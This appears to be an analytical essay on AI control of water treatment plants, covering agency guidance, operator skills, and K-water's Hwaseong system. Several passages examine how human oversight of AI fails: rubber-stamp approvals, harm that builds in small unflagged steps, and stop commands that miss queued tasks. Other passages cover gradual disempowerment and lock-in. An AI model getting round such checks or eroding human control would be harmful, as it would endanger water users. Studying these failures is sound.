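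They advise owners to limit how far AI controls equipment without a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision. One reason is that when an AI acts directly on a plant, a problem can grow before operators notice it. Where an AI changes the control logic, they recommend thresholds or independent sensor readings that bring a person in at predetermined points. They also want owners to decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant stops using it.

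The document's advice on fallback accepts either conventional automation or manual operation. A utility whose plant drops back to fixed PLC rules has followed that advice even if nobody on its staff can run the plant by hand. The only support for keeping staff able to do so comes from the document's warning about skills and its remark that human oversight keeps people trained for emergencies. The whole document is voluntary. Its contributors include Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks, which sell the kind of security products that owners following the advice might buy.

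The agencies' warning against letting language models make safety decisions is based on reliability. As models improve, that warning gets weaker, while the warning about skills gets stronger because staff have fewer occasions to step in. Unlike Bainbridge's argument for human command, one based mainly on the errors of 2025 models will therefore need repeated revision.

### What water professionals argued in 2026

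Most water professionals who wrote about AI in 2026 agreed with the agencies, and several of them sell software or advice to utilities.

Supporters of keeping trained people in charge often start with the operator's judgement. Caleb Taylor, a Virginia plant director, told WVTF that his staff have to look at the water themselves and make sure the chemicals are working. In Water Online's *Who Will Replace Your Best Operator?*, Mike Karl describes an incident from 2003, when he was less than six months into his first operating job. A homeowner rang to report a roaring sound at a water tank. A level sensor had drifted out of calibration, so the pumps had never shut off and the tank was overflowing. The SCADA system displayed an alarm, but nobody was watching the screen, and nobody had set the alarm to stop the pumps or notify staff.

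A wire from the overflow switch to the pumps would have prevented the overflow without any judgement. Karl needed judgement afterwards, to work out how long the town could manage with the pumps off and what tank level would keep enough pressure and enough water for firefighters. The answers weren't in the construction documents, and his manager was new as well. Karl now runs OCore, which sells software for capturing this kind of knowledge. He has a commercial reason to tell the story, but he still wants the operator to remain in command.

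T&D World's *Aging Infrastructure, Aging Workforce* describes a similar case in the electricity industry, a storm outage at a cooperative in the American Midwest that lasted longer because only one veteran knew the line had an unusual second route for power. According to the article, newer operators tend to trust the screen even when it is incomplete. Supervised AI control depends on people who will doubt the screen, but a supervisor who has never seen it be wrong has little reason to.

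Writers disagree about how much AI should be allowed to do. A speaker in the Australian Water Association's *AI in the water sector* would never let it adjust valves or pumps, partly because AI does not inherently understand the laws of physics. However, programmable logic controllers don't understand physics either, and they routinely adjust valves and pumps.

Inside Water's *Sydney Water urges ethical AI adoption in digital utilities* reports that Dean Page, an executive at Sydney Water, prefers to hand over control in stages. People start "in the loop", where engineers and operators review the AI's results. They move to "on the loop" and finally to "in command", where they set policy and boundaries and leave the daily decisions to the system. People practise least in this last stage, although its name suggests the most human control. Unless Sydney Water also schedules practice, its staff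 could lose the ability to run a plant themselves.

Andy Bochman gives the most detailed plan in *AI Guardrails #1* and the papers that followed it. He works for West Yost, a consultancy that sells services to utilities. He would run any AI in advisory mode first, test it under conditions designed to make it fail, and keep it separate from the control system so that a bad recommendation can't reach a pump without going through a person. For each function the AI might influence, engineers should ask what physical device prevents disaster if the AI is wrong. A dosing pump, for instance, should have a maximum rate that no software can exceed.

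Bochman also wants utilities to protect their ability to run by hand. Many water utilities can still do so for extended periods, he writes, while the electricity industry lost the ability when it digitised. He proposes drills called "A Day without SCADA", "A Week without Power" and "A Month without AI". He thinks only the best-resourced utilities should experiment with AI agents in or near operations, and the other 99% should wait. Waiting is hard on small systems, which can't afford operators and which, Bochman says, face the most pressure to adopt AI and have the least capacity to manage it.

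In a briefing, the International Society of Automation, a professional body for control engineers, calls generative AI "not permissible for autonomous control in high-consequence control systems". The society's reason is that a language model's answers vary, but developers can turn down the randomness, and human operators vary too. A better reason is that a small change in the input can lead to a different answer, and nobody can test every input.

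The agreement is also narrower than the number of articles suggests. Dhanasekar, Meeker and Karmous-Edwards (2026) write in *The Augmented Operator* that the goal "is not an autonomous water plant". Dhanasekar and Karmous-Edwards then joined Bochman and three others in writing Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, which announces a guide to safe use of AI and rejects both hype and fear. The Water-AI Nexus, a centre that the Water Environment Federation helped to found, has published principles for keeping people "firmly in the loop" (Water Environment Federation, *Water-AI Nexus Releases New Insight Report*, 2026). Phrases like this are easy to endorse because they commit a utility to so little. Amazon, which sells AI services, is another founder of the centre (WEFTEC, *Water-AI Nexus*).

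### The rubber stamp

Critics say that the person in the loop may contribute nothing useful. *AI Agents in Your Water Utility*, from the software vendor Qatium, describes an imagined team of AI agents that gather data and run simulations. A coordinating agent then gives the operator one clear recommendation to approve, which supposedly keeps the operator in control. But an operator who sees one option and an approve button has little to go on except the AI's record, which will usually be good. Nobody can tell from a log of approvals whether the operator thought about each one.

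Karl's Water Online column cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that supports the critics. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where the AI alone was better than the person, adding the person tended to make results worse. The tasks, which included spotting fake images and forecasting demand, are very different from running a sewage works, but the result is a reason to doubt that a human check can only help.

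Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI proposes a dose change every half hour and one proposal in 2,000 is dangerous. An operator who must approve every change sees 48 proposals a day and a dangerous one about every six weeks. Few people would still be reading carefully by then. If the AI instead makes small changes by itself and asks for approval only for changes of more than 10%, which come up twice a day, the operator has time to examine each request. About one request in 83 is then dangerous, provided that every dangerous proposal is a large one.

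This argument supports limits and explains why the agencies advise bringing people in at set thresholds. But limits on single changes fail if the danger builds in small steps. An AI following a slowly failing sensor could raise the dose by 2% at a time without ever asking a person, so the plant also needs a cap on the total change in a day.

Bochman imagines a harder case, in which an AI saves $2 million in electricity in a year by running the pumps in a new sequence. Each pressure surge stays within the normal range, but together they wear out the pipe joints, and in the second year a main bursts and causes $100 million in damage. An operator asked to approve each pump change would have approved them all. Bochman suggests mechanical pressure limits, but a limit set at the edge of the normal range wouldn't have stopped the surges either. An engineer would have to look back over months of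 data and think to count the surges.

Supporters of human command also want staff to test the AI's advice independently. *Building The Augmented Operator* (Emily Newton, 2026) recommends training operators to compare it with laboratory results or a jar test, in which staff stir different doses of coagulant into samples of the raw water and see which clears it best. A jar test doesn't depend on the AI or the plant's online sensors, so it makes the checking that Bainbridge called impossible an ordinary task. It also keeps operators in practice at choosing a dose.

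This reply conflicts with how some of the same people describe the job. Dhanasekar and colleagues insist that the person in the loop must not be a formality, but they also expect the job to evolve from "doing", which includes manual sampling and hands-on inspection, to "reviewing" dashboards and alerts. Operators find out that a dashboard is wrong by sampling and inspecting, and without that work they see only what the AI reports. A utility that wants a real check would probably have to keep some of the manual work even after the AI has made it look unnecessary.

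Drills and rotation keep operators able to take over. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift. If that period lasted an hour, an operator working alone on twelve-hour shifts would get about 170 hours of practice a year, though most of those hours would be quiet. Newton adds simulated storms and equipment failures, with refresher training and regular assessments. Out-of-practice staff could send bad water to the town during a live drill, so the interlocks should stay on throughout.

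An override also has to work when somebody uses it. If an AI agent has a queue of actions waiting, stopping the current one may leave the rest to run. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* makes this point about Charlotte Water in North Carolina. The utility drew up its AI framework with its employees, and the article argues that the framework should now be tested in operation.

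### The wage bill

The other objection to keeping trained people in charge is the cost. At South Platte Water Renewal Partners, 15 operators cover a 48-acre sewage works around the clock. At the median US wage, they cost about $900,000 a year before benefits. Filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people, so about three operators are on site at any time. A fault at the inlet can back up untreated water into other parts of the plant in about four minutes, so leaving the plant unstaffed would be a serious change.

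Some utilities have already cut staff. The KY-TN Water Professionals Conference's *The future of Operations* (2026) describes a sewage plant in Murfreesboro, Tennessee, that cut its operations staff by 67% in five years. Sydney Water's workforce fell from 30,000 in earlier decades to about 4,000, which Page credits to automation and digital systems. However, Water Online's *What Would Your Best Operator Do With 40 Hours A Month Back?* (2026), which reads like supplier marketing, says that labour savings in the water industry are rarely about downsizing and that utilities use the hours for neglected work. Two examples can't show how common staff cuts are, but they do show that adopting the technology doesn't guarantee that jobs will be kept.

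A city can afford to keep its trained operators. Keeping all 15 instead of cutting ten would cost about $600,000 a year, or $6 per resident in a city of 100,000. Drills without the AI would cost little by comparison. If the AI saved a plant $50,000 a year in electricity, turning it off for a month would cost about $4,000. Whether $6 per resident is worth paying depends on how often the operators would prevent a failure, and advocates of keeping them give no figures for that.

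A village can't pay for this, so keeping a person in charge there requires sharing an operator with other plants. Sharing also gives operators more practice. The five standby operators in the earlier example would each take over about once a decade. If they covered 20 such plants instead of one, they would get ten calls a year between them, or two each. The plants would need to be similar enough for experience at one to apply at the others, and they should not all be in the same valley, where one storm could set off alarms at all 20 in a night.

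## The worry about dependence and loss of public control

The case for keeping trained operators assumes that they will sometimes do better than the AI. But even if the AI always dosed chlorine more accurately and coped better with storms than any person, it would still leave the town with no other way to run its water. The town would have lost know-how, and perhaps also its power over whoever runs the service.

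### Forgetting how the water works

The English novelist E. M. Forster described the loss of know-how in his 1909 short story "The Machine Stops". People live underground in separate rooms, and a worldwide Machine brings them air, food, water and conversation. Its builders left full directions, but each later engineer learned only part of them, until "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". Small things start to go wrong, such as the bath water smelling, and people complain but get used to them. Eventually the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down too. Nobody can fix it, and the people who depend on the Machine die.

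Forster's story can't show that this would happen, and its world has only one Machine and no engineers who practise on a spare. But parts of it apply well to a waterworks. Complete manuals don't help much if nobody can put the parts together, and customers with no alternative may accept water that slowly gets worse.

The Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, calls the modern version "enfeeblement". Its report *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how people could become dependent on AI without any AI coup. They hand over tasks for convenience, life gets faster and more complicated, and the only practical way to manage it is to hand over more. They have few reasons left to learn, and they lose their understanding of how civilisation works. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell,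 who compares people in that position to "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that each step towards dependence on AI can make sense to the person who takes it. Water utilities already have a version of this problem, because a utility that trains an operator pays the whole cost and a neighbour can then hire the operator away. If AI lets every utility stop training operators, each may expect to borrow staff from the others in an emergency, and none will have anyone to lend.

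In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger worry that weakened institutions will mismanage hazardous technologies they have inherited. The worry applies to the many waterworks that store chlorine as a pressurised gas, which can kill people if it leaks. Critch and Krueger want society to track measures such as numeracy and attention span so that people notice a decline. A utility could similarly count each year how many staff have recently run each part of the plant by hand.

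### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people can vote or take their money elsewhere, and partly because institutions need people's work. A government that lives on taxes needs productive citizens, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. Governments that live on oil revenue, often called rentier states, need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. If AI did most of the work, other governments and companies would also lose this reason to serve people, and people would have less leverage to defend their votes. This could happen without any AI being hostile, if AI became the cheaper choice in one job after another.

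Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to replace them. This could hurt a waterworks long before AI is good enough to run it. School-leavers who expect the job to disappear won't spend years qualifying for it. The plant then can't fill its vacancies, and its managers have to automate whether or not the AI is ready.

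Households can't switch to another water utility, but they can still vote or complain to a regulator. The utility also depends on its operators, who usually live nearby, drink the water, and can refuse a bad order or tell a newspaper about it. A developer could build an AI that refuses dangerous orders too, but the town might have no say in which orders it refused.

The value of the operators' independence is hard to judge. Walkerton's operators drank the water they supplied, and it didn't make them careful. Flint's laboratory supervisor objected in writing, and the city went ahead anyway. But inquiries study failures, and nobody records the times when an operator talked a manager out of a bad decision.

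The argument is fairly weak when applied to one waterworks. The utility would still need its customers' money, so it wouldn't resemble an oil state unless AI had also taken most of their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with what happens when AI replaces people nearly everywhere, and one plant adds little to that. Essential services may still matter out of proportion to their small share of jobs, because a public that can't run its own water or power would find it hard to resist anything else.

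Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. He thinks a slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition is unlikely, because in practice people notice what is happening, organise and push back. Paris is a good example from the water industry. The private companies Veolia and Suez distributed the city's water for 25 years, until the city let their contracts expire and took the service back in 2010. The new public operator took on many of the companies' staff, who knew the network.

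If a model on a supplier's servers had been doing the staff's work, Paris would have had to buy it or build another. Jedlička gives a good reason to doubt that people would gradually become dependent without objecting. But they might object too late, and he himself lists lock-in among the mechanisms that will shape how AI spreads.

### Who holds the model, the data and the know-how

A utility that holds the trained model, the plant's data and the know-how to judge the results can change supplier fairly easily. If it holds only the data, it could have another firm train a new model. If it lacks the data, a new supplier would have to start almost from nothing, and without the know-how, nobody at the utility could tell whether the new supplier was any better.

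Veolia, which manages more than 3,800 drinking-water plants and 3,200 sewage plants, has a partnership with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. Mistral supplies the model, and Veolia the data and operating knowledge. Staff can ask questions about a plant in ordinary language, look up procedures and receive recommendations. The partnership announcement describes employees as "co-piloting" plants, but the operator makes the final decision, according to LeMagIT's *IA générative : Veolia satisfait du choix de l’internalisation*. At a waste-burning plant, for example, the AI might recommend opening a zone to 26% to improve combustion, and the operator would accept or reject the change.

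Noémie Sayada, who leads Veolia's work on AI agents, told LeMagIT that the company built its own platform partly to avoid depending on a supplier. The platform can use models from several developers, and she says Veolia can move a data source from Google's cloud to Microsoft's in minutes. Replacing a model that controlled a plant would take much longer, because the utility would want to test the new one through at least a year of weather. In April 2026, Veolia announced that it would also rely on Amazon to host AI tools for optimising its water treatment worldwide.

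Veolia's independence from Mistral also does little for the towns that hire Veolia. A town whose waterworks Veolia runs may not hold the plant's data or employ anyone who knows the plant, and Veolia's platform could make the town more dependent on the company.

Saur, another French water company, has a partnership with the American data firm Palantir to manage its contracts, which can run to thousands of pages. More than 300 Saur staff use Palantir's software to track the targets and reporting duties in them. The work announced so far doesn't include running plants, but Saur could still come to depend on the software to know what it has promised each town.

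The South Korean state company K-water comes closest to handing over a plant, but it uses its own AI, which controls all eight treatment processes at its Hwaseong works, according to Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management*. In October 2025, K-water and OpenAI agreed to explore developing a language model for water. Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025) lists frameworks for autonomous plant operation among the aims. A memorandum signed in May 2026 plans cooperation on wider use of AI in water management, generative AI suited to K-water, research on climate disasters, and selling the technology abroad. Neither agreement puts OpenAI in charge of a plant.

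Asia Business Daily's *Korea Water Resources Corporation and OpenAI Join Forces* reports that K-water plans to use its own foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers can adapt, in Korea to keep control of its data. Abroad, it wants to spread its technology through OpenAI's national-scale projects, so a foreign city that bought it might depend on both companies. The Korea Times' *K-water signs MOU with Austin to share AI water management technology* (2026) reports that K-water signed a memorandum with Austin, Texas, in October 2026 on sharing technology and running trial projects. Its AI plant technology has also passed a vote on a draft international standard. A standard could reduce dependence if it let a city replace K-water's product with a competitor's.

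None of these partnerships is old enough to show how hard it would be to leave. The closest comparison is France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, which has used Palantir since 2016. In June 2026 the prime minister announced that the French firm ChapsVision would replace it. But Boursorama's *Palantir assure que son contrat avec la France reste "pleinement en vigueur"* reports that the government had renewed Palantir's contract for three years only six months earlier, to avoid a gap while staff trained and prepared for the move. Intelligence Online's *Palantir vs. French PM* (2026) says the new system will probably take months, perhaps years, to become fully operational. The state can end the contract early but would have to compensate Palantir, according to Mondaq's *Palantir Quitte La DGSI*. The DGSI still has its analysts, but a waterworks that had let its operators go would also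 have to find new ones while continuing to supply water.

### How dependence becomes hard to undo

A utility could decide in one budget meeting to stop teaching operators to run the plant by hand, and nobody would notice a difference for years. If a crew of 15 all had the skill, 7.6% of them left each year (the national rate of job openings), and no newcomer learned it, about seven would remain after ten years. After about 16 years, there would be too few to staff even one post around the clock, and after twenty about three would be left. Those who remained would probably be out of practice.

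Rebuilding the skill requires skilled operators to teach it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each one can train two others in two years, so the number of skilled operators triples every two years. A plant with three left would have nine after two years and a full crew within four. A country with 1,000 left would need between eight and ten years to return to the present 131,000. A fall from 10,000 to 1,000 would add only about four years to the recovery, but a country with none left would have to hire from abroad or learn from books.

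Training courses can disappear faster than operators. The course in Roseville began with 11 students. If utilities stopped asking for skill in manual operation, a class that small would soon be empty, and the college would reassign the room and instructors. The licensing authority might then drop manual operation from its exam, and towns could no longer rely on a certificate to identify who was able to take over.

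New operators also need a plant that they can run by hand, with a switch on each pump that bypasses the computer, a wheel on each large valve and gauges that people can read on the spot. These cost money to install and maintain, and an owner who expects nobody to use them will be tempted to leave them out of the next plant. Pumps and control panels typically last 15 to 25 years and concrete tanks 50 or more, so a town could be stuck for decades with a plant that has no room for manual work. Where rules such as the Great Lakes design standards require that staff be able to run the equipment manually, a regulator would have to relax them first, which would at least make the decision public. Some of the automated plants that Villez and Fiske hope to see may never have had staff who could run them by hand.

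A town can also outgrow manual operation. Suppose a crew working by hand can treat 9,000 cubic metres of water a day, and an AI that runs the filters closer to their limits can treat 12,000. Once the town uses 11,000, returning to manual operation would cause a shortage, even with an excellent crew.

Lost records make these problems harder to fix. Operators need drawings that show where buried valves are and notes that explain the reasons for operating limits. A controller's log usually lists each action without the reason for it, and if the log is in the supplier's format, the utility may lose access when the contract ends. Sayada describes Veolia's AI as building a "collective memory" of what has worked. That could become the best record a plant has had, provided that staff can read it without the AI.

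The losses also reinforce each other. Trainees need teachers, teachers need a plant with hand controls, and the engineers who would refit those controls need the drawings. The town would still own the plant and could switch off the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it while losing any workable alternative.

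### Grids, specialists and scarce experts

Modern societies already depend on power grids that very few people can run. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, a small number of engineers restored most of the supply within a day. This is a good answer to Forster and to the Center for AI Safety's broad version of enfeeblement, in which people in general lose their understanding of how things work, because most people never knew how to run a waterworks. But the recovery depended on specialists who knew how to restart the grid, so the example doesn't answer the worry that the specialists will disappear too.

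A small corps of specialists trained to run plants by hand would address much of that worry. A thousand people at the median operator's wage would cost about $60 million a year before benefits, or about 18 cents per US resident. They would have to practise on real plants that still had hand controls. They couldn't run the whole country's water, since a thousand people can fill only about 240 round-the-clock posts and the United States has nearly 50,000 community water systems, but they could help in local failures and teach others. If they all worked for the AI's supplier, a town would depend on that supplier for emergency help as well.

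A corps of specialists would not resolve the concern Kulveit and colleagues raise, because a government that needs only a thousand specialists has hardly more reason to listen to everyone else than one that needs none. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have over institutions and limiting AI's role where it would take away too much of that influence. In water, public ownership of the plant, its data and the AI model would help. K-water shows that a state company can build its own AI, though few cities could afford to.

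Dependence on scarce human experts is also fragile, as the storm outage in the American Midwest and the outbreak in Walkerton showed. A village whose only operator is about to retire has little independence to lose, and might gain some from AI because it could keep a spare copy of a model. This answers objections that assume towns are self-reliant today, but only if the village holds the copy itself. Otherwise, a supplier could withdraw from every customer in the same week, whereas experts retire one at a time.

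An AI that can run a plant can probably also teach people to run it. If a town wanted to leave its supplier over price while the AI still worked, the AI could train a whole crew at once on the town's own plant. In the earlier example, that would take about two years, even with no skilled operators left. This seems to me the best reply to the claim that lost skill can't be recovered, but it fails if the AI stops suddenly or the plant has no manual controls. The supplier would also have little reason to help a customer leave, so the town would need to negotiate a contract guaranteeing the training and two years' notice before it let its last operators go.

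## Can AI run a treatment plant without staff?

By 2012, some Dutch water companies were using conventional automation to run their treatment plants unattended at night. At Hwaseong in South Korea, the best-known plant where AI makes operating decisions, staff still work shifts around the clock. The plants with the fewest staff have mostly not been the ones with the most AI, so neither kind is good evidence that AI can run a plant without staff.

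### Unattended plants in the Netherlands

Worm (2012), in *Integration of drinking water treatment plant process models and emulated process automation*, reports that some Dutch companies had fully automated their plants and kept only "an office hours' watch". If one programmable logic controller (PLC) fails or loses contact with the others, the remaining PLCs keep running their own processes on the last setpoint or measurement they received. This is safe as long as the water doesn't change much. The companies also keep spare equipment, protect their sources and use two separate barriers against germs, so they need little or no chlorine in the pipes. The average Dutch household had low water pressure for less than 17 minutes a year, and planned maintenance caused more than nine of those minutes.

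The industry cut its staff from 8,449 full-time posts in 1991 to 4,893 in 2007, and service stayed good. Worm warns that spare capacity might have hidden a growing risk, because investment also fell. In 2008 it was €323 million, about half the annual amount the companies needed by one estimate. Staff numbers and investment later rose again.

Someone was still responsible for the water at night. In Worm's account, the plant operator had become an "operation supervisor", who was responsible for the water from source to tap and presumably took the night alarms. The companies had also left the rarest jobs, such as running a plant when two pieces of equipment fail at once, to the supervisors because automating them wasn't worth the cost. At PWN, one of the companies, the youngest of the 17 supervisors was 42 in 2011, and a new one needed two years of training.

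Dutch utilities have since extended remote running. Software that predicts water demand lets Waternet, Amsterdam's water company, work without staff on night and weekend shifts, according to *Waternet introduces automation across its network* by Haskoning, which supplies the software. ICT Group's *Fifteen Wastewater Treatment Plants in one High-Tech Control Room* describes how the Rijnland water board, which serves 1.3 million people, wanted central control of its 15 sewage works and more than 70 pumping stations. Sewage works can therefore run with few people on site too, provided that operators monitor them from a control room and somebody can drive out.

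Conventional automation is weaker at choosing setpoints. *Model-Based Control of Drinking-Water Treatment Plants*, another Dutch thesis, points out that the results depend on which operator is on duty, and that extensive automation leaves operators with less attention for each part of the plant. K-water has tried to have AI choose the setpoints instead.

### Eight processes at Hwaseong

From January 2021 to April 2022, K-water piloted AI control at its Hwaseong works, which can treat 260,000 cubic metres of water a day. Sensors send readings to the plant's SCADA system, and models trained on past data calculate new control values. The software then operates the equipment itself, according to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, a company presentation (Shin, 2025), lists what the AI does in each process.

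| Process | What the AI works out | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Coming level in the treated-water tank | Inlet valves |
| Chemicals | Type of raw water and coagulant needed | Coagulant dose |
| Mixing and flocculation | Mixing the water needs | Speed of the stirrers |
| Disinfection | Time in the settling tank and chlorine lost there | Chlorine dose |
| Sedimentation | Amount of sludge | Timetable for removing sludge |
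| Filtration | Number of filters needed and water level in each | Timetable for the filters |
| Carbon filtration | Number of filters needed and water level in each | Timetable for the filters |
| Ozone | Ozone left in the water | Ozone dose |

The models make new predictions every one to five minutes. K-water trained them on one to three years of operating and experimental data. Most combine many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the readings. Another method looks up the most similar past cases. These methods are much simpler than a language model, so Hwaseong's system doesn't show the limits of current AI.

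Before the AI set the coagulant dose, an operator tested the raw water in the plant's laboratory, compared the result with a reference table and chose a dose by judgement. Shin says that responding to a sudden change this way took more than 30 minutes. At full capacity, about 5,400 cubic metres of water would enter the plant in 30 minutes and get the old dose. If the AI responds within five minutes, about 900 cubic metres would.

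The software first sorts the raw water into one of ten types, using its temperature, pH, turbidity and electrical conductivity. The types include normal water, high turbidity, heavy rainfall and excessive algae. Each type has its own model, because the right dose for a given turbidity differs between muddy water and water full of algae. The software applies the dose that the model predicts, then corrects it based on the quality of the treated water. When a storm arrives, the software should detect the change in water type and switch to another model.

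Leaders of the American Water Works Association visited the K-water plant in November 2025. AWWA (2025) described AI controlling the major processes, including inlet valves, dosing, filtration and energy use. Their account supports K-water's description of what the AI controls, but a tour can't show how often operators correct it.

### The people still there

The Hwaseong plant had 25 employees in October 2024, working two shifts in teams of four, according to Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *A1-HRD 17th Meeting* (2025), which describes a visit by Asian water utilities. The same page reports that people play only a minimal part in setting chemical doses and that the plant serves about 7,000 people. That population figure can't be right for a plant of its size, so the staffing figures may be wrong too. If they are correct, keeping four people on duty at all hours would take about 17 employees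 working 40-hour weeks, leaving about eight for everything else.

A plant of this size would probably need some of those people for sampling, repairs and chemical deliveries even if AI chose the doses. They also have to judge the AI. *마키나락스, 수돗물 생산 현장에 생성형 AI 심는다* (이, 2026) reports that K-water's operators have had trouble seeing the reasons for the AI's decisions. K-water has hired MakinaRocks, a Korean AI company, to build a trial assistant that explains those decisions to operators. The assistant will use a language model, draw on operating data and internal documents, and run on K-water's own servers, cut off from the internet. The project suggests that K-water expects to keep operators.

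K-water's AI also has less authority over some equipment than over dosing. According to K-water, its energy management system "suggests optimal operation plans" for pumps, and its maintenance system detects faults and proposes causes. On the ladder described earlier, Hwaseong combines advice with supervised AI control.

### What K-water says it saves

K-water finished extending the system to 43 large plants in 2024. It spent 48.1 billion won ($34.6 million at the exchange rate in Shin's slides), and the government paid 30% of that. Asia Today reported in May 2026 that K-water saved 9.4 billion won in 2024 and 11 billion in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the investment would pay for itself in a little over four years, not counting upkeep. The savings were 20% of the investment in 2024 and 23% in 2025, slightly less than the quarter that Asia Today estimated K-water recovered in the first full year.

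The savings come mostly from somewhere other than the control of the treatment processes. Shin breaks down the yearly total as follows:

- $3.15 million from inspection, where sensors replace some checks by staff
- $1.94 million from chemicals and disinfection
- $1.44 million from electricity
- $0.25 million from accidents that the cameras are supposed to prevent

Nearly half comes from predictive maintenance, which a plant could adopt without letting AI control anything. The list has no separate line for operators' wages, although inspection may include some labour. The accident figure can only be an estimate, because nobody can count accidents that didn't happen.

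All these figures come from K-water or from partners repeating them, and they differ slightly. Shin's slides give the yearly saving as $6.65 million, $6.76 million and $6.79 million in different places, which is a harmless difference. A more important problem is that the 2024 saving may be partly a forecast. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page from an infrastructure certification scheme, gives 9.5 billion won a year as a projection for the 43 plants. Almost the same sum appears elsewhere as the saving in 2024, when K-water was still completing the expansion.

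The percentages differ more widely. K-water says chemical costs fell by more than 4% and electricity costs by more than 5%. Blue Dot reports that Hwaseong cut chemical use by 14% and power use by 10%, and that "labour efficiency", which it doesn't define, rose by 78%. The two sources may have used different baselines, or Hwaseong may have done better than the average plant. Blue Dot also reports a carbon reduction rate of 117%, which makes sense only as a share of some target. These inconsistencies are a reason to trust the lower figures.

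A separate trial supports a modest saving. The Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology used seven models to predict a water plant's coagulant dose every hour, and tested each prediction on a virtual copy of the plant before applying it. Asia Economy's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports that chemical use fell by an average of 6.88% over 12 weeks, while turbidity stayed at or below 1 NTU (the standard unit of cloudiness). This figure may describe water that had not yet reached the filters. If it describes filtered water, it is a loose limit, since US rules require most plants of this kind to stay at or below 0.3 NTU in 95% of samples. The trial also covered at most one season and part of another.

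K-water's spending averages about $800,000 a plant. A plant in Ho Chi Minh City agreed in April 2026 to pay a similar amount for the system, 1.1 billion won ($810,000), according to The Korea Herald. For a village of 1,000 people, that would be a one-time cost of about $800 each, though a tiny plant would presumably need less equipment. Round-the-clock staffing would cost $252 per resident each year, so the system would soon be cheaper if AI replaced the staff, but K-water hasn't tried running a plant that way.

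The customers so far are large plants. *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입* (주, 2026) describes a second contract in Vietnam, for a Hanoi plant that can produce 300,000 cubic metres a day. The AI will predict and control the coagulant and chlorine doses, and K-water will expand its role in stages.

Busan's motives are closer to those of small towns. The city sells water for 85% of what it costs to produce, and its skilled workers are retiring faster than it can replace them, according to Seoul Shinmun's *스스로 판단하고 운영까지… 부산 상수도 'AI 스마트 혁신'* (2026). The city plans to finish an AI-run plant by 2029 as part of rebuilding waterworks that date back 80 years. The Korean government is also considering AI for more than 400 local plants, Asia Today reports. Those plants would test the staffing argument much better than K-water's large ones.

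### Level 1 of 3

K-water's strategy, adopted in August 2022, has three levels: early, advanced and full autonomous operation. In May 2026 its plants were at Level 1, Asia Today reported.

The target for 2030 is less clear, because the same article gives it once as fully autonomous plants and once as Level 2. Three months earlier, Segye Ilbo's *한국형 ‘AI 정수장’ 국제표준 초읽기* reported that K-water would introduce full autonomous operation by 2030. Two weeks after the article on levels, Asia Today's *정수장 점검 61% 로봇이 맡는다…휴머노이드 전환까지 추진* repeated that aim and added that K-water now uses its AI to assist people. Full autonomy is probably the ambition, and Level 2 is probably what K-water expects to reach. The plants were still at Level 1 nearly four years after the company adopted the strategy, so moving up two more levels in the next four years would be fast.

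Level 3 does not have to mean full AI control either. In its AI strategy, K-water (2025) plans a "stepwise expansion of unmanned autonomous operations", and a plant can be unmanned while people elsewhere stay ready to take over. K-water already has a centre for the Han River basin that decides how many supply pumps to run, adjusts flows and responds to emergencies. Running the plants from such a centre would be a larger version of the Dutch arrangement, with AI choosing the setpoints.

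Some descriptions of the present system go further than its level justifies. Blue Dot's page claims that the AI "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". Asia Today reports accuracy above 95% for autonomous operation but doesn't explain what counts as accurate. If it meant that 95% of decisions were right, a model that decides every five minutes would make about 14 wrong decisions a day. Most would be small dosing errors that the model corrects at the next reading. A few could be serious, and average accuracy doesn't show which ones.

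### Robots on the rounds

K-water plans to spend 26 billion won to put one four-legged robot in each of 44 large plants by 2030, starting with Hwaseong and three others. The robots will patrol, inspect equipment and help respond to accidents. K-water expects them to do 61% of condition checks, in which staff look for visible faults. It is also considering robots that assist in the laboratory or cut the grass, and hopes to eventually replace all these robots with humanoid ones. Contracts for the first four plants were due around August 2026, with installation from the end of the year, so there are no results yet.

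K-water expects the robots to save 2.25 billion won a year, so recovering their cost would take more than 11 years. Few machines that walk around a wet plant every day are likely to last that long without costly repairs. Better reasons for using the robots are probably the data they collect and safety, since a robot can check a chemical store without risk to a person.

The 61% covers checks but not the repairs that follow, so a person would still have to replace a leaking seal that the robot found. The remaining 39% may include the hardest checks. A plant with one robot and no staff would also need somebody to come and recover the robot when it fell over. If K-water meets its plan, it could probably run quiet nights with nobody on site and send a crew in the morning. Some Dutch companies were doing this without robots in 2012.

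### A sewage trial

From February to July 2024, SK ecoplant, a South Korean environmental company, tested AI control at a sewage works that can treat up to 70,000 cubic metres a day. Earlier software had only advised the operators, but in this trial the AI chose the blower settings and applied them itself. Compared with the period before AI, the blowers used about 37.2% less electricity and chemical use fell by 25.3%, according to Asia Economy's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*.

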